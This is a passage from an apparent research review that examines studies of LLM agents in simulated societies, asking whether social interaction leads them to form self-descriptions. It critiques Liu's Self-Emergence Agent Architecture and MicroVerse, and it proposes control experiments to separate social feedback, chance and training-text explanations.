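The personality files had the largest effect on how much the agents wrote. An agent designed to explain things wrote 261 words at a time on average, while one designed to speak rarely wrote 9. An agent with the default file wrote 92. Four agents with the default file but different rules about autonomy and memory wrote between 66 and 93, and wiping an agent's memory after each session had no consistent effect on length. Each condition had only one agent, and the instructions that started each session told the agents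 with special personalities to follow those personalities. But the results give little sign that a week of social life outweighed what the designers had written.

The default file begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." If an agent with this file later writes about becoming someone, it may only be paraphrasing its instructions.

Two larger studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about how much agents change. *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents over a month, reports that agents matched their stated personas poorly and matched them less the more they interacted. They also moved further from those personas after receiving many upvotes. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents generally changed little, frequent posters changed least, and there was no movement toward a common style. Both could be right, because an agent can write in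 a consistent style that doesn't match its stated persona. To show that upvotes cause agents to change, researchers would have to assign upvotes at random.

### The Self-Emergence Agent Architecture

Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, makes the most direct claim that social contact produces a self, and cites both Cooley and Mead. In the proposed design, five agents start with the self-description "I am a neutral individual." Each agent observes how the others behave and reflects on its own behavior, which changes how likely it is to enter one of four states: calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. The program also prompts the model to rewrite each agent's self-description from its last 20 memories, then includes the result in the agent's next prompt.

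Liu reports results, but not for this complete system. The main experiment is a numerical simulation without a language model. Each state has a fixed behavior *b*, consisting of three numbers for cooperativeness, risk-taking and expressiveness. Each agent also has three numbers, *n*, representing its personal experience. These start out the same for everyone and then wander at random. After an agent spends a step in a state, its preference *V* for that state changes by

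0.05 tanh(2*r*), where *r* = cos(*b*, *n*) − 0.80 + noise

Here cos(*b*, *n*) measures how well the behavior fits the agent's experience. The chance of entering a state is proportional to its original probability times *e*⁴ⱽ. At the start, the pessimistic state has a fit of 0.97. Ignoring noise, one visit raises the odds of entering it again by about 7%, and ten visits at the same fit would nearly double them. All four states start with a fit above 0.80, so whichever state an agent happens to enter first tends to gain an early advantage over the others.

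Over 600 steps, the agents developed different habits. Groups of five ended up with an average of 2.8 different dominant states. In the control condition, the program calculated the same kind of reflection but never applied it, so the agents' probabilities couldn't change. The very small p-values Liu reports for this comparison therefore show little more than that the update rule worked as written.

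The larger problem is that the agents in this simulation don't influence one another. The program stores the group's average behavior, but this doesn't affect what any agent does next, so five agents run separately would diverge in the same way. Liu plans experiments with isolated agents but reports no results from them. The simulation's "self-model" is a running average of an agent's past behavior, and it doesn't affect the agent's actions either.

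Liu then used a real language model, DeepSeek-Chat, to interview the simulated agents. The prompt gave the model each agent's dominant state, its trait scores and how far those scores were from the group average, and told it to cite the differences. Interviews with agents that had developed different habits shared less wording (an average overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.39 for the controls), but these agents also had more varied profiles to describe. The prompt also named the experimental condition, and one control agent remarked that its consistency "fits the control condition".

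In another test, the model played five agents deciding whether to send a party to look for supplies. The prompts told each agent to stay true to its disposition. Afterwards, each had to name the agents it most and least agreed with. In the published transcript, all five agents said they agreed least with the impulsive Agent 1, including Agent 1 itself. Agents 2, 3 and 4 each said they agreed most with themselves. The model seems to have judged the discussion as an outside reader, without working out which speaker it was supposed to be. The program that reads about Agent 7 without recognizing itself fails in the same way, and the result is weak evidence of the boundary between self and others that Liu wanted to demonstrate.

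### Why an ordered self-description doesn't show a need

If a program prompts an agent to rewrite its self-description, the agent will produce one even if it is alone. Other agents may influence what the description contains, but its existence doesn't show that the agent needs it to deal with them, just as a company's mandatory weekly self-assessments don't show that employees need them to do their jobs.

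Making revision optional is more informative. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents in a simulated desert with little water. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a copy it could edit. When the importance ratings of an agent's new memories passed a threshold, the program showed it both profiles and prompted it to say whether it had changed. Five agents revised their profiles in a 40-step run with a threshold of 40, two with a threshold of 80, and one with a threshold of 150. There was only one run at each threshold, but the pattern suggests that revision depended partly on how often the program gave agents the opportunity.

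In longer runs, 27 of the 111 moral limits that agents added to their profiles concerned self-deception. One wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues warn against reading this as hard-won self-knowledge, because seeing two profiles side by side may suggest to the model that it ought to have changed, and its training may favor this kind of moral language. They haven't yet run the same society without personas, which would help separate these causes.

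### Three explanations for the differences

Identical agents could come to describe themselves differently because of how others respond to them. If an agent's neighbors keep calling it cautious, it may start to describe itself as cautious, as Cooley would expect.

But chance and memory could have the same effect without any neighbors. Suppose an agent starts with two notes about itself, one reading "bold" and the other "cautious". At each step, it picks a note at random, acts accordingly and adds another note of the same kind. If its first act is bold, its chance of acting boldly next is two-thirds. The share of bold notes eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Two such agents will end up 33 percentage points apart on average, even if they never meet. Liu's simulation works in much the same way.

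The descriptions could also come from the model's training text, which is full of leaders, mediators and pessimists. A small change in the prompt might make the model start playing one of these characters. This could explain why the same personality type was the most common in all of Takata and colleagues' conditions. The explanations could also combine, since the characters could come from training, an agent could take one on by chance, and its memory and other agents' replies could then keep it in character.

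### Controls that would separate them

The table shows what we should expect if one of these explanations were mainly responsible.

| Test | Others' responses | Chance and memory | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate agents for as many steps | Agents differ much less | Agents differ about as much | The same familiar characters appear |
| Shuffle feedback between agents | Self-descriptions follow the feedback received | Self-descriptions still follow the agent's own past | The same familiar characters appear |
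| Change the language model | Self-descriptions still follow feedback | Agents still drift apart | Different characters appear |

Takata and colleagues' isolated agents received only a notice that there were no messages, so they may have developed fewer personality types because they had less varied material to read. Isolated agents should receive as much new text as the others, perhaps weather reports or puzzles.

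Short ratings would be easier to shuffle between agents than full conversations, which would end up with replies that made no sense. Suppose ten copies of a model sell cars, and buyers rate each copy "careful" or "careless". Researchers could give one agent's ratings to another and check whether the recipient's self-description changed to match them. As in the credibility test, some agents should see the same ratings labeled as another seller's.

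These tests would show where the content of a self-description comes from. To test whether an agent needs one, researchers could delete it and see whether the agent does worse with others. They would also have to remove passages about the agent from its other memories, or it could reconstruct the description. For some agents, they should replace the description with an equally long passage about something else, to check whether changing the prompt is itself harmful. If deleting the self-description impaired performance on a solitary task just as much, it would be a general aid rather than a specifically social one.

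In a related experiment, *Project Sid* (2024) compared the roles agents took up in 30-agent Minecraft societies with and without a "social awareness" module. But removing that module is different from removing an agent's self-description, and an agent's role doesn't measure how well it deals with others.

A deletion test could show that these agents use their self-descriptions, but not that social life led them to write any. To test whether it did, researchers could give agents a blank notebook without telling them what to write in it. Some agents would bargain repeatedly with partners who remember them, while others would do equally difficult work alone. If the bargainers wrote more about themselves, and earned less after researchers erased those notes, that would be much better evidence that social demands lead agents to form self-models. Researchers should also check which kind of note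 matters, because a bargainer might need only a record of its reputation, such as "buyers 3 and 8 don't trust me".
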